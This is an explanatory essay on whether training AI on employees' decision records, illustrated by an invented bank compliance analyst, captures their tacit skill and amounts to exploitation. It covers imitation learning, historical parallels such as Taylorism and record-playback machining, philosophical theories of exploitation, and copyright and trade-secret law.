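# Training AI on Records of Workers' Decisions: Does It Take Their Thinking, and Is That Exploitation?

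## How a worker's decisions become training data

Training AI on workers' decisions means using an employer's records of past cases, and of what its staff did with them, to build software that handles similar cases. This is a form of machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Critics say the practice takes workers' skill and judgement as well as the output their wages paid for. Defenders say the records are a product of the job and the employer has already paid for them.

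Compliance review is a good example. Reviewers check transactions, customers, documents or posts against laws or rules, and decide whether to clear, escalate or block them. They make many similar decisions, which their employers must record whether or not anyone plans to train a model. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) lists record-keeping among eight activities that European rules on money laundering require of financial firms.

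### One alert

In this invented example, Marta is an analyst at a bank where software checks payments against a set of rules. The software raises an alert because a café has received €9,400 from a company in a country it has never received money from before. Marta opens the customer's profile, reviews a year of payments and asks the owner for an invoice. It arrives the next day and is for the sale of a used coffee machine. She closes the alert and types two lines explaining why.

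| What Marta does | What the bank's systems store |
|---|---|
| Receives the alert | The rule that fired, its threshold, the payment, the time |
| Looks up the customer | The screens she opened and their order; the profile as it stood that day, including one earlier alert |
| Asks for a document | Her message, the owner's reply, the invoice |
| Closes the alert | The verdict "dismiss", her user name, the time |
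| Writes her reasons | "One-off sale of used equipment, invoice matches amount and payer. No link to earlier alert." |

Marta also read the invoice twice, because its layout reminded her of forgeries she had seen two years earlier, and then decided that it was genuine. No system recorded this. If a colleague had asked what convinced her, she would have struggled to answer.

Real alerts have much the same parts. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, describe an alert as trigger data, transactions and customer details, which an analyst reads against the bank's policies before choosing to dismiss it, keep monitoring or escalate. Escalation takes a lot of work. Axelsen and colleagues cite benchmarks of about two hours for an average report of suspicious activity and up to 21 hours for a complex one. Lee (2025), in *Teaching Machines to Spot What Matters*, a consultant's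 article, puts false alarms as high as 95% at some institutions, so the typical record in a bank's files is a closure like Marta's.

### From thin records to thick ones

A decision record is a stored account of a case and what a worker did with it. A one-word verdict, such as "dismiss", stored beside the alert's data is enough to train on. Lee explains how a closed alert becomes a labelled example, a case with its answer attached, for a model that sorts alerts into suspicious and not suspicious. By his account, firms in 2025 were still throwing away their false alarms, apart from retuning their rules by hand every year or two.

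The sequence of actions shows a model how the worker investigated, so it can learn to ask for the invoice, while a model trained only on verdicts can just sort alerts. The sequence also provides more training data, because Marta's one case becomes several smaller examples. In one, she has only the alert on the screen and opens the profile. In another, she sees an unexplained payment and writes to the owner.

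A rationale, meaning the reasons given for a decision, also indicates which facts counted. The alert contained dozens of details, and Marta's two lines mention only a handful. They leave out the forgeries because they are brief and she wrote them for an auditor after she had made up her mind. Sometimes the worker writes no rationale and a model supplies one later. FTI Consulting's *Beyond Speculation* (2026) recommends using two models for sanctions checks. The first learns from past decisions to classify new alerts, and the second generates text documenting why each alert was classified as it was. The consultancy concedes that this text may not perfectly reflect the first model's logic.

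A log of the screen and keyboard also records what the worker looked at, for how long, and what she typed and deleted. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), an economics paper on who owns workplace expertise, describes office software that records an employee clicking through applications and copying data between forms, then builds a bot to repeat the routine. In April 2026, Meta announced a far broader programme that logs its own employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Such a log would finally record Marta's second reading of the invoice, but only as a pause, without the reason for it.

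A worker's corrections to an AI's draft can also become training data. If the software proposes "escalate" and Marta changes it to "dismiss", the record holds a wrong answer and a better one for the same case. *ComplianceNLP* (2026), a paper on software that looks for gaps in firms' compliance with regulations, reports a deployment in which analysts review every output and the system logs their disagreements. In Lee's version, a reviewer who rejects an output also picks a reason from a fixed list. Corrections add little data, but they cover cases the model still gets wrong, so one correction is probably more useful for training than a reviewer's agreement on ninety obvious false alarms.

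### Imitation learning

Imitation learning is training a model to give the decision that a person gave in the same situation. Its plainest form goes by the name of behavioural cloning, which *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) traces to work by Pomerleau in 1989. The model receives a recorded case and assigns a probability to each possible decision. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that the decision the person really took becomes a little more probable. It repeats this over all the cases, usually many times. As a formula, it chooses the parameters θ that

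maximise Σᵢ log p_θ(decisionᵢ | caseᵢ)

where i runs over the recorded cases and p_θ(decision | case) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to a decision in a case. The logarithm makes confident mistakes costly: the sum drops steeply if the model gives almost no probability to something an analyst in fact did. Textbooks often put a minus sign in front and minimise, as the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) does, which comes to the same thing.

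Suppose the bank's files hold 100 alerts that look alike in every stored detail, and that analysts closed 95 of them and escalated five. Let p be the probability that the model gives to closing. The sum is then 95 log p + 5 log(1 − p). It is highest at p = 0.95, where it comes to about −19.9 with natural logarithms, compared with −29.2 at p = 0.80 and −24.0 at p = 0.99. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) gives the general result for the simplest kind of model, one that keeps a separate entry for each situation. Cloning reproduces the observed frequency of each action in situations the data cover, and spreads probability evenly across the actions in all others. Larger models can generalise to new cases, but may not handle them as the analyst would have.

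The formula does not take into account whether a decision was right. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that behavioural cloning assumes the expert acts optimally. If eight of the 100 payments were laundered money and the analysts' five escalations were all among them, the three they missed would still be in the data as good examples of closing.

The model will do worse than the analysts, who chose which five alerts to escalate using something the files do not contain, perhaps a customer's evasive tone on the phone. Without that information, the model gives every such alert the same 5% chance of escalation. If the next hundred include eight bad payments, escalating at that rate would catch fewer than one of them on average. If the bank always takes the likelier verdict, the model closes all hundred. A record that included the customer's tone would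 let the model distinguish these cases, which is one reason employers might want to record more than verdicts.

An employer could avoid copying its staff's mistakes by training AI on actual outcomes instead of staff decisions. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, describes a student who built one version of a stock-market forecaster from an expert's past predictions and another from what the Dow Jones index then did. Compliance departments seldom have that choice. Danish firms filed over 80,000 reports of suspicious transactions in 2023, and fewer than half received any follow-up, according to Axelsen and colleagues. When an analyst dismisses an alert, that decision is usually the only label available for training.

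### Training, fine-tuning and looking up precedents

A bank can use these records in several ways, which differ in how much of the resulting skill comes from its own staff. One is to train a model from scratch, so that everything the model can do with an alert comes from the bank's files. Banks have long used predictive models of this general type against fraud.

Fine-tuning takes a general language model, already trained on a large amount of text that includes laws and guidance on money laundering, and trains it further on the employer's own cases. A small number of cases can be enough to improve the model. The software in *ComplianceNLP* scored 84.1 at finding compliance gaps before it had any examples from the institution, and 86.3 after the developers fine-tuned one component on 50 examples. (The score, called F1, accounts for both missed gaps and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.) The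 gain was largest, from 78.4 to 82.7, on cases where the institution failed entirely to meet a rule. On these figures, the local examples usefully improved an ability the software mostly had already, and any estimate of how much of a model's skill came from the employer's staff should account for that.

The bank can also leave the model unchanged and let it look up past decisions as precedents. Torres and colleagues call the store of past decisions "case memory". When a new alert comes in, their system filters the available evidence by factors such as customer, rule type and geography, ranks what remains by similarity, and gives the best matches to a language model together with the relevant policies. The model must then cite the items that support its recommendation. They tested the design on synthetic data, because banks do not release real data, and evaluated the system as a whole, so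 their results do not show what the precedents contributed. *CTRAG* (2026), a study of automated compliance checking, offers more direct evidence on that question. Its models tended to disagree with human reviewers over indirect compliance, where a third party's measures satisfied a requirement on the firm's behalf. Adding worked examples to the models' instructions, without any training, brought their verdicts closer to the reviewers'.

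For Marta, the difference is partly about control. A precedent stays in a database with her name on it, and if the bank deletes it, later answers no longer draw on it. Fine-tuning spreads the influence of her cases across millions or billions of parameters, so the bank cannot easily remove it.

### Why firms turned to examples

A bank that wants software to judge as Marta does could ask her for her rules and program them in. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers tried this in many fields, interviewing specialists and turning their answers into "if this, then that" rules for programs known as expert systems. Bloomfield noted in a study of one such tool that the interviews could take months, largely because the experts found it hard to put what they knew into words. Michie, who ran a laboratory in Edinburgh, reported that the more complex the task, the less of it an expert could explain. The computer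 scientist Edward Feigenbaum had already called this difficulty the bottleneck of applied artificial intelligence.

Marta's sense that the invoice was genuine is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". Cyclists keep their balance without being able to say how, and people recognise a familiar face by features they could not list. Medical students who have learned the symptoms of a disease from a textbook still have to practise on patients under a teacher's supervision before they can diagnose it.

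Apprentices acquire such skills from examples, and Michie proposed that machines do the same. His best evidence was a comparison of two ways to diagnose 19 soybean diseases. Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist, worked with engineers to write down diagnostic rules, which got 83% of 376 new cases right. A program that learned its own rules from 307 past cases got all but one right. Jacobsen improved his rules to 93%, then gave up and adopted the program's as his reference. The comparison somewhat favors the method because the training examples carried confirmed diagnoses, and a program can surpass an expert more easily by learning from correct answers than from the expert's own judgments. Bloomfield, who examined a commercial program from Michie's laboratory, thought the approach needed criteria for choosing suitable domains.

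In Polanyi's account, a pupil who learns from a teacher's examples has to use their own intelligence to work out something the teacher could not say. If a model reaches the same verdicts as Marta, those verdicts alone don't show whether it has done this or reached the answers some other way.

Cullen and colleagues use the term "knowledge supply" for the part of a worker's know-how that ends up in records and so becomes available for training. Marta adds to hers with every alert she closes, mostly without thinking about it. When her bank trains a model on those records, does it obtain the judgement behind her verdicts as well as the verdicts? If it does, has the bank paid for that judgement through her salary, or has it exploited her, meaning taken unfair advantage of her?

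## The case that it takes workers' thinking without paying for it

Critics would answer that the bank has exploited Marta. In its fullest form, their argument has five premises.

1. Marta's wage pays for the alerts she decides today. It does not pay for her ability to decide them, which she built up over years and takes with her if she leaves.
2. Her decision records contain some of that ability, over and above the verdicts.
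3. Training moves this ability into a model that the bank owns, can copy, and can go on using after she has gone.
4. She could not freely refuse. Recording is a condition of the job, and she may not have known what the bank would do with the records.
5. The bank pays her nothing for the transfer, and may leave her worse off by it, because it no longer needs her as much.

Each premise rules out an innocent explanation of what the bank did. If her wage already covers the ability, the bank has paid for it. If the records hold only her verdicts, the bank has kept only the work it ordered. If training yields no lasting asset, the bank has gained nothing from her beyond that work. If she could have refused, she agreed to a bargain, though perhaps a poor one, and if the bank paid her for the transfer, the transfer was a sale.

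"Taking" is an odd word for this, because Marta knows as much after the training as she did before. But she may no longer be one of the few people who can supply that judgement, which would give her less power to ask for a good salary.

### Taylor and the workman's "principal asset"

Employers collected their workers' knowledge long before they had computers. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, recommended the practice in *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) as part of a system in which managers study each job and then prescribe how to do it. He observed that workmen had learned their trades by word of mouth and by watching each other, and that even the best foremen knew far less than the men under them did collectively. He called the workmen's knowledge the "principal asset or possession" of every tradesman. He wanted managers to gather it, classify it and reduce it to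 rules that "replace the judgment of the individual workman".

Taylor therefore accepted much of what critics say about the transfer, but he denied that it was unpaid. He wanted both employer and employee to prosper, and he promised a bonus of 30 to 100% to men who finished their prescribed task on time. His best-known subject, a labourer at the Bethlehem Steel Company whom he called Schmidt, went from loading about 12½ tons of iron a day for $1.15 to loading 47½ tons for $1.85. On those figures, the company's wage cost per ton fell from about nine cents to four.

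Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), a Marxist history of work, reports that the bonuses did not last. Once employers could enforce the faster pace, they cut the rates as far as the labour market allowed, leaving workers with little more than the going wage. Taylor himself complained about the cuts. This matters for premise 5 because an employer who pays for workers' knowledge at first may stop paying once the transfer is complete.

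Braverman's central idea is that managers separate conception from execution, or planning the work from carrying it out. They collect the workers' knowledge, reserve it for a planning department, and then use it to dictate each step. He thought the same could happen to office work. In a bank, a small team could use a model to decide how to judge alerts, while the remaining analysts follow its instructions on the cases it passes to them.

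Workers recognized the threat at the time. An editorial in the *International Molders Journal*, which Braverman quotes, called craftsmanship the wage worker's one great asset and said its essence was "something stored up in the mind of the worker". The writer feared that employers would collect this knowledge and dole it out again as minute instructions.

In his defence, Taylor told a committee of the US House of Representatives that many workmen had the brains to develop a science of their own work, but that none had the time or money for the experiments, so management had to pay for them. His research on metal cutting partly supports him. It lasted 26 years and involved at least 30,000 tests, so much of the resulting knowledge came from experiments and not from what machinists already knew. Marta's bank can make the same argument about the engineers and computers it pays for, but the cases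 it trains on came from its analysts.

### Record-playback

Taylor needed people to study workers and write the rules, but after the Second World War engineers found a way to record a skilled worker's movements directly. Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984), a history of industrial automation, describes two rival ways of automating machine tools such as lathes. In numerical control, a programmer specified every movement in advance from a drawing of the part. In record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the machine's movements, which the machine then repeated.

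Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, engineers at General Electric, demonstrated a record-playback system in 1947 that was accurate to a thousandth of an inch. Peaslee said it captured even the adjustments a machinist made unconsciously, such as those for tool wear. Holmes's boss called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", which would let firms hire cheaper operators for everything else. The engineers made the recordings themselves, without the company's machinists, and Holmes recalled that they never told the union, which had won a bitter strike at the plant the year before.

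General Electric nevertheless dropped the system in favour of numerical control. Noble argues it did so because managers wanted control of the shop floor more than they wanted the machinists' skill. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at the company, said that with record-playback the machinist still decided speeds, cuts and output. Orrin Livingston, a consulting engineer on the project, remembered that managers liked numerical control because they could write down what they wanted in their offices, without having to argue.

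Noble also reports less political reasons for the outcome. The control mechanism introduced errors in both recording and playback. The demonstration model was unfinished, and the sales staff spoke only to toolmakers, never to the workshops that might have wanted it. The US Air Force, the most influential customer, wanted shapes that no machinist could cut by hand. A specialist in numerical control wrote to The New York Review of Books that Noble's argument did not work for the machine-tool industry. The engineers' recollections are good evidence that control mattered to managers, but they do not establish that it decided the outcome.

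The story also complicates the critics' case, because recording machinists' skill left them with some power. Each new part needed a new tape, which a skilled person had to make. Erik Christenson, a consultant to Britain's Trades Union Congress, surveyed automatic machines in 1968 and found that machinists kept control of the process, and their old pay scale, only where firms used record-playback or some other form of manual programming.

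Marta has less protection than those machinists. A model can judge alerts that no analyst has seen, whereas a tape could only repeat one part and went wrong if the metal or the temperature changed. The bank needs new decisions from its staff only when the rules or the launderers' methods change. The analysts' remaining bargaining power probably depends on how often that happens.

### Wage theft, expertise theft and "cognitive property"

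In *AI and the hidden wage theft of automation training* (2026), Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, responds to Meta's plan to log its employees' keystrokes. He argues that workers have long had to explain their jobs to their replacements, and that now doing the job can itself be the handover, with no successor present. He calls this "stealth wage theft" and a "hidden double shift" because, in the same hour, the employee produces both today's output and the material for a system that may later do the job, while the employer pays only for the output.

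De Stefano's charge of wage theft is a moral one, though the term usually means that an employer withholds pay the law requires. He thinks existing law in Canada and the United States gives workers few ways to resist, and he wants legislatures and unions to change that. Of the existing options in Canada, he thinks constructive dismissal is perhaps the most promising.

Marta's double shift is only figurative, because closing an alert takes her just as long whether or not the bank trains a model on it, and the bank had to keep a record anyway. It also isn't wrong in itself for an employer to get more out of the same hour, as the bank would by buying her a faster computer. De Stefano's argument therefore depends on the further claim that producing training material is a separate function, which Marta never agreed to perform for that wage.

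The claim that workers are not paid for their thinking is more convincing when training the AI takes up their time. De Stefano cites an academic editor who corrected the work of new "assistant editors" and learned only later that they were an AI system. Her fee went down, although she said that fixing the system's errors could take longer than editing from scratch. Analysts who correct an AI's drafts, or who write longer notes so that a model can learn from them, are in a similar position. De Stefano also cites a Communications Workers of America survey of AI data workers, in which 36% of respondents said they were training AI to replace their own jobs. This is weak evidence about people hired for other work.

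In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) include "expertise theft" among the problems that public policy should address. They write that firms increasingly train AI on their employees' expert performance, though few employees would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them. They reject the view that people should get nothing when a machine learns to imitate and compete with them, though they do not regard all AI training as theft of intellectual property.

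They don't say how many firms do this. Their warning that the expert then becomes expendable is also in some tension with their claim earlier in the paper that AI will usually work better as an expert's collaborator than as a substitute.

Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that managers have a reason to make some workers replaceable. These workers earn more than their outside option, meaning what they could get if they and the employer failed to agree, because the firm depends on what they know. Making them replaceable can benefit shareholders even if the technology lowers overall productivity, as long as profits rise. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at these workers' tasks. If Marta is one of them, the model could let the bank offer her smaller raises even if she keeps her job.

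Some critics extend the charge to people who are not employees. Websites have asked visitors to prove they are human by picking out traffic lights in photographs, and then used the answers to train image software. These critics say that companies are extracting "humanness", meaning people's ability to perceive and judge. The visitors receive no wage, mostly do not know that they are training anything, and solve the puzzle for another purpose. Marta receives a wage and may know about the training, but she also did the work for another purpose, because she wrote her two lines for an auditor and the bank put them to a different use.

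When a user sued Google over these puzzles, a US court agreed in 2016 that the company had profited, but saw no appreciable loss to users because no reasonable consumer would expect payment. Critics find this circular, since people do not expect payment for something nobody has ever paid for. Premise 1 has the same problem, because what workers and employers assume a wage covers is poor evidence of what it should cover when their work is put to a new use.

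In a parliamentary committee, the Canadian MP Bonita Zarrillo gave the example of workers who answer phone calls as they always did while their employer captures the calls so that generative AI can answer later ones. In the transcript on openparliament.ca, she describes this as taking people's thoughts and opinions, and their "intellectual property and cognitive property". The term "cognitive property" has no settled legal meaning. It also assumes that workers still own their know-how when they use it on paid time, which critics still have to show.

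### What about a human apprentice?

One objection is that human apprentices also learn by watching, and a bank isn't accused of theft for seating a trainee next to Marta. De Stefano replies that training another worker is "relational", whereas hidden capture makes the worker more of a tool.

This reply conflicts with the opening of his own article, where he calls having to train the people who may replace you one of the most degrading experiences at work. His examples are outsourcing, restructuring and redundancy, where the trainees are human, so a relationship with the trainee evidently does not prevent the wrong. The lack of a relationship is not enough to create the wrong either, since few people would object if a new analyst learned a great deal by reading Marta's closed alerts in the archive without ever meeting her.

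Premise 3, which concerns who ends up owning the skill, gives critics a better reply. Training an apprentice adds a skilled person to the trade. She keeps what she learns, can work only so many hours, and can leave for another bank, and the bank still has to pay her or someone else for that kind of judgement. But the bank owns the model outright and can run it on every alert in every branch, which can reduce its need for skilled people.

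Critics who give this reply concede that learning from Marta's work is not wrong in itself, and that secrecy is a separate complaint, which the bank could answer by telling its staff. They are then objecting to who owns the copy and how it affects Marta's bargaining position.

### Three theories of exploitation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an advantage unfair, and so about what counts as exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) sets out the main theories. Which of the critics' claims must be true for the practice to count as exploitation depends on the theory.

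Karl Marx argued that workers own no factories or machines, so they have to sell their capacity to work to those who do. In his account, the wage covers roughly what it costs to keep the worker alive and working. The worker produces more value than that in a day, and the employer keeps the difference, which Marx called surplus value. He measured the rate of exploitation as S/V, where S is surplus value and V is the value paid to workers as wages.

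Suppose Marta's work is worth €400 a day to the bank after its other costs, and the bank pays her €200. The rate is 200/200, or 1. If the records she creates are worth another €50 a day as training data and her pay stays the same, the rate rises to 250/200, or 1.25.

Marx could not have counted the extra €50 under his own theory, in which value comes from labour time. Eight hours of her work create the same value whatever the bank does with the records. Economists have largely abandoned that theory. The calculation does fit a revision by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued that employers exploit workers by taking part of the value of what the workers make, whatever the source of that value.

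On this view, the records need not contain any of Marta's reasoning for this to be exploitation, as long as they are worth something, and it makes no difference whether she loses her job. But the theory also implies that the bank was exploiting her before it trained anything, as almost every profitable employer exploits its staff. It therefore implies only that training AI on her decisions makes an existing wrong somewhat worse, and cannot explain what is especially wrong with the practice.

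The economist John Roemer defined exploitation in terms of who owns what. Roughly, one group exploits another if the second would be better off, and the first worse off, if the second left society with an equal share of society's property. If that property includes the bank's model, the analysts may well count as exploited. But anyone who thinks the bank rightly owns the model will reject the equal split, so applying the test requires first deciding who should own the model, which is the question in dispute.

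In the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's theory, the fair price is the one that would emerge in a competitive market where neither side was ignorant of the relevant facts or under undue pressure. A deal can be unfair by this standard even if both sides agree to it and gain from it. For example, someone who sells a bottle of water for $1,000 to a hiker lost in the desert exploits her, even though the water saves her life.

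Whether the bank exploits Marta depends on what an analyst would charge if she knew that the bank would train a model on her files and she could choose among several similar banks. If such analysts would ask for at least €46,000 a year and Marta gets €45,000, the bank underpays her by €1,000 a year. This would be exploitation even if she were content with the job and kept it until she retired. Informed analysts would presumably also ask for more if they risked losing the job.

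Nobody observes this market, so the fair price is hard to estimate. One older standard in economics is the worker's marginal product, which is what the employer would lose without that worker. By this standard, the bank might owe Marta almost nothing for her records. If 200 analysts have each closed thousands of similar false alarms, removing one person's files would barely change the model, even if all 200 analysts' files were worth millions.

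*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* presents a deeper difficulty, drawn from a familiar puzzle. If it would be permissible to offer someone no deal, and she validly consents to a deal that is better for her than none, it is hard to see what is wrong with that deal. The bank had no duty to hire Marta, and she prefers the job with recording to no job.

This argument is strong against a recruit who knew the terms, but weaker if the bank began training on the records of people who already worked there. Their alternative was to keep their jobs on the terms they had accepted. The bank was free not to hire them years ago, but that does not obviously entitle it to change those terms now.

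Domination theories explain exploitation by the power one party has over the other. Nicholas Vrousalis holds, roughly, that exploitation is using one's power over a vulnerable person to enrich oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his account as one that does not refer to fairness. Wood (1995) similarly holds in *Exploitation* that to exploit people is to use their capacities by taking advantage of a vulnerability. Wood does not think this is wrong by definition, but says we find it shameful to do and degrading to suffer.

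These theories fit De Stefano's complaint that surveillance treats workers as instruments for extracting their own know-how while they have no meaningful say. The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Marta's bank has little power over her in this respect if she could easily move to one that does not train on its analysts' files, but leaving would not help her if every bank does it. A bonus would still leave her without a say, so people who hold this view tend to want a vote or a union agreement more than a payment.

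Like the Marxian theory, this one risks condemning too much, because employers use their power over staff for profit every day. Critics can answer that recording is a special case. Ordering Marta to work on Saturday doesn't make her easier to replace, but transferring her know-how does, and that strengthens the bank's power over her in future.

| Premise | Unpaid surplus labour (Marx, Cohen) | Fair price (Wertheimer) | Domination (Vrousalis) |
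|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The wage pays only for decisions | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| 2. The records contain some of the ability | Not needed if the records have value | Not needed, but raises the price | Not needed |
| 3. The employer gains an asset | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| 4. The worker could not freely refuse | Needed, but about having to take a job at all | Ignorance or undue pressure is enough | Needed |
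| 5. No payment, and perhaps a loss | Payment below the value produced | Payment below the fair price | Not needed |

None of these three definitions makes exploitation depend on Marta losing her job. Some other definitions do require harm. Allen Buchanan, for example, defines exploitation as the harmful use of a person merely as an instrument for one's own advantage. On that definition, whether Marta is exploited depends largely on what "worse off" means in premise 5. She might earn more after the bank installs its model than she did before. She would still be worse off than she should have been if fair terms would have given her a larger raise.

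## The case that it is an ordinary use of paid work

Defenders think Marta's bank did what employers do every day. It paid someone to do a job, kept the paperwork and used it to do the job better. They deny that the bank took anything her wage did not cover, and some deny that she lost anything.

### Who owns the records

They argue that the records legally belong to the bank. Mondaq's *Work for hire law*, a guide for business owners, quotes the first part of the US Copyright Act's definition of a work made for hire: "a work prepared by an employee within the scope of his or her employment". The Ninth Circuit's *Copyright interests work made for hire by employee*, a model jury instruction, adds that the employee must have made the work at least partly to serve the employer. The employer counts as the author and owns the copyright unless the two sides have agreed otherwise in writing. If an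 analyst in New York writes a guide to spotting forged invoices as part of her job, her bank can copy it, sell it or train a model on it without asking her.

European rules vary more. Rättzén (2025), in *Bridging the Workers' Data Value Gap in the Age of Corporate Automation*, explains that copyright initially belongs to the employee in Germany, France and Sweden, and to the employer in Spain and the Netherlands. He thinks these defaults matter little because employment contracts routinely assign the copyright to the employer.

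Copyright does not protect most of Marta's records, however. It covers original expression, not facts, and the US Supreme Court held in 1991 that raw data is not original. Her verdict, the time she gave it and the order in which she opened her screens are facts. Her two-line note is probably too short and routine to qualify. Cullen and colleagues point out that the doctrine was meant for products such as reports and designs, and that records of how people work were once neither valuable nor feasible to collect.

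So the doctrine doesn't make the bank the owner of its logs, but it doesn't make Marta the owner either. The bank controls them because they sit on its servers, and because contracts often claim whatever an employee produces, whether or not copyright protects it. Rättzén notes that this is usually enough, since no other law gives the worker a competing right to the data as such. (Data-protection law does give her some say over information that identifies her.)

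Wilkins (2026), in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*, reports that the bankrupt Spirit Airlines sold employee records, Microsoft Teams messages and millions of emails to Google for $10 million. The flight attendants' union objected and won an agreement to anonymise the data, and a federal judge approved the sale in November 2026. Mary Fosse, a Washington state legislator, complained that state law lets employers treat their workers' messages like scrap metal, and she is sponsoring a bill to restrict such sales and the use of workplace data for training.

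Defenders are therefore largely right about what US law now permits. But that can't settle whether the practice is fair, because Fosse and other critics think the law should change.

### An employer's secrets and a worker's skill

Critics can also answer with trade secret law, which separates an employer's information from an employee's skill. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), an influential summary of US law, defines a trade secret as business information valuable and secret enough to give an advantage over others. The payment size at which a bank's software raises an alert would probably qualify, since money launderers and rival banks would both want to know it.

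Marta's ability to spot forged invoices would probably not qualify as a trade secret, even if she developed it entirely at the bank. According to Hrdy's *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox* (2019), courts in all fifty states refuse to treat an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience as a trade secret. They originally wanted people to be able to improve at their work and take their skills to another job. A Massachusetts judge quoted in the Boston Bar Association's *Distinguishing employees general skill or knowledge from protectable trade secrets* reasoned that without such a rule no salesman could work for a competitor.

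Courts have trouble applying the rule. The bar association found no Massachusetts court that had set out a test, though judges often consider how much experience the employee had before taking the job. Saunders and Golden (2018), in *Skill or Secret?*, also describe inconsistent decisions. Hrdy complains that many courts ask only whether outsiders know the information, or whether the employee knew it before she was hired, and so overlook skills she learned on the job. Some courts go further and apply the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets a judge bar a former employee from a new job because she could not help using her old employer's secrets there. Dogan and Slater (2023) want policymakers to reject the doctrine, partly because it can restrict workers who never signed a noncompete agreement.

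Critics see the rule on general skill as evidence that a wage does not buy the skill itself. In *Cabletron v. Allied* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire quoted a 1929 appeals court's statement that "time creates no prescriptive right in other men's labor". A prescriptive right is one gained through long use. The 1929 court added that an employer who expects more must secure it by contract.

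Defenders can accept all this and reply that Marta can still take her skill to another bank, as the rule allows. The rule limits what her employer may forbid her to do, but not what it may copy. They seem to be right about this too, because the rule protects a worker whose former employer sues her but doesn't give her property in her skill that she could sue over. Chen (2026), in *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning*, considers the rule alongside privacy, copyright, publicity and contract law, and concludes that workers have a "rights mirage", or the appearance of protection without real control. Chinese law is no clearer. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University, quoted in Work in China's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*, places AI copies of employees in a grey zone between labour law, intellectual property and the rules on digital technology.

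The outcome favours the bank. It can keep its model as a trade secret because the model is valuable and outsiders cannot see it. If Marta leaves, the bank keeps a copy of whatever the model learned from her, but she is not allowed to take a copy of the model. Training could conceivably reduce what she is free to take with her. Once the bank has turned a pattern she recognised by feel into explicit information, it could claim in court that the pattern is a company secret, and a judge who considers only whether outsiders know it might agree.

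### Firms have always studied how work is done

Before Marta closed her first alert, she probably took a course and read a manual, both based on what earlier analysts had learned. Defenders see the model as the next edition of that manual. Ajunwa (2025) criticizes the practice in *AI and Captured Capital*, but she concedes that employers have long collected data about their workers, and that technology is making this easier and, in many industries, inevitable. She asks how firms and workers should share control of the data and the profit from it.

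Employers also have an understandable reason to train AI on workers' decisions. Burns (2026), in *Tomorrow, we’ll search experience*, writes that professional firms lose decades of judgement when experienced people retire or resign, and that AI could preserve it. Global Neighbours' *When employees leave their AI clones carry on working* describes the same aim among companies in China, which increasingly want employees to turn their instincts into prompts and workflows for AI systems.

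Meta said it was recording its employees' keystrokes because software meant to operate computers needs "real examples of how people actually use them", as The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers to capture mouse movements* reported. The company also promised to record only certain apps and websites and to use the data only for training. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta’s AI agent progress is slower than expected* reported that Meta had paused the tool by July, and that its chief technology officer told staff an internal review had found that Meta had not trained its models on any of the data.

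De Stefano agrees that employers have always learned from their workers, but argues that AI changes the scale. Software can follow every worker all day, which no manager could do. Yet scale alone doesn't obviously turn a fair practice into an unfair one. If a bank may study a thousand of its closed alerts to write a manual, it is not clear why studying a million would be unfair.

A better reply is that the records contain things the manuals left out, including how people coped when a routine failed. The Aspen Institute's *The Future of Workers and AI* observes that Taylor's prescribed routines did not account for broken drill presses, or for workers who swapped stations to get around a problem. Workers still had to know how to handle such situations, which made them harder to replace.

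Defenders also rely on this difference between the records and a manual to explain why the records are valuable. O'Connor, in *Training AI models might be the chance for a workplace power play*, argues that in many professions the knowledge that would make AI powerful is still in employees' heads. She gives the example of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, which tested several general-purpose models on picking out news relevant to its decisions and found that they were usually right only about half the time. If a manual contained everything that mattered, Bridgewater could have given it to the models. Defenders cannot easily argue both that the records are valuable because they go beyond the manual and that using them is no different from writing one.

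### Marta still has her skill

Defenders think the decisive fact is that Marta knows as much after the training as she did before. Economists call know-how a non-rival good because one person's use of it leaves no less for others.

Her pay can fall all the same. Cullen and colleagues show how in a mathematical model of wage bargaining. The firm and the worker split what they gain by reaching a deal, so anything the firm could produce without the worker reduces the amount they have to split. Suppose, as before, that Marta's work is worth €400 a day to the bank and that she and the bank split this equally, so she earns €200. After training, the bank could get €100 of work a day from the AI with nobody at her desk. Hiring her now adds only €300, and her half is €150:

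wage = ½ × (400 − A)

where A is what the AI produces without her. Her skill is the same as before, and her pay is €50 lower. The formula ignores what she could earn at another bank. Including it would raise both wages by the same amount, so the fall would still be €50, or more if the other banks had trained models too.

The AI might also make Marta more productive. If she could do €500 of work a day with its help, she would add €400 to what the bank could produce without her, and half of that would bring her pay back to €200. So the effect on her pay depends on how much the AI helps her compared with how well it does without her.

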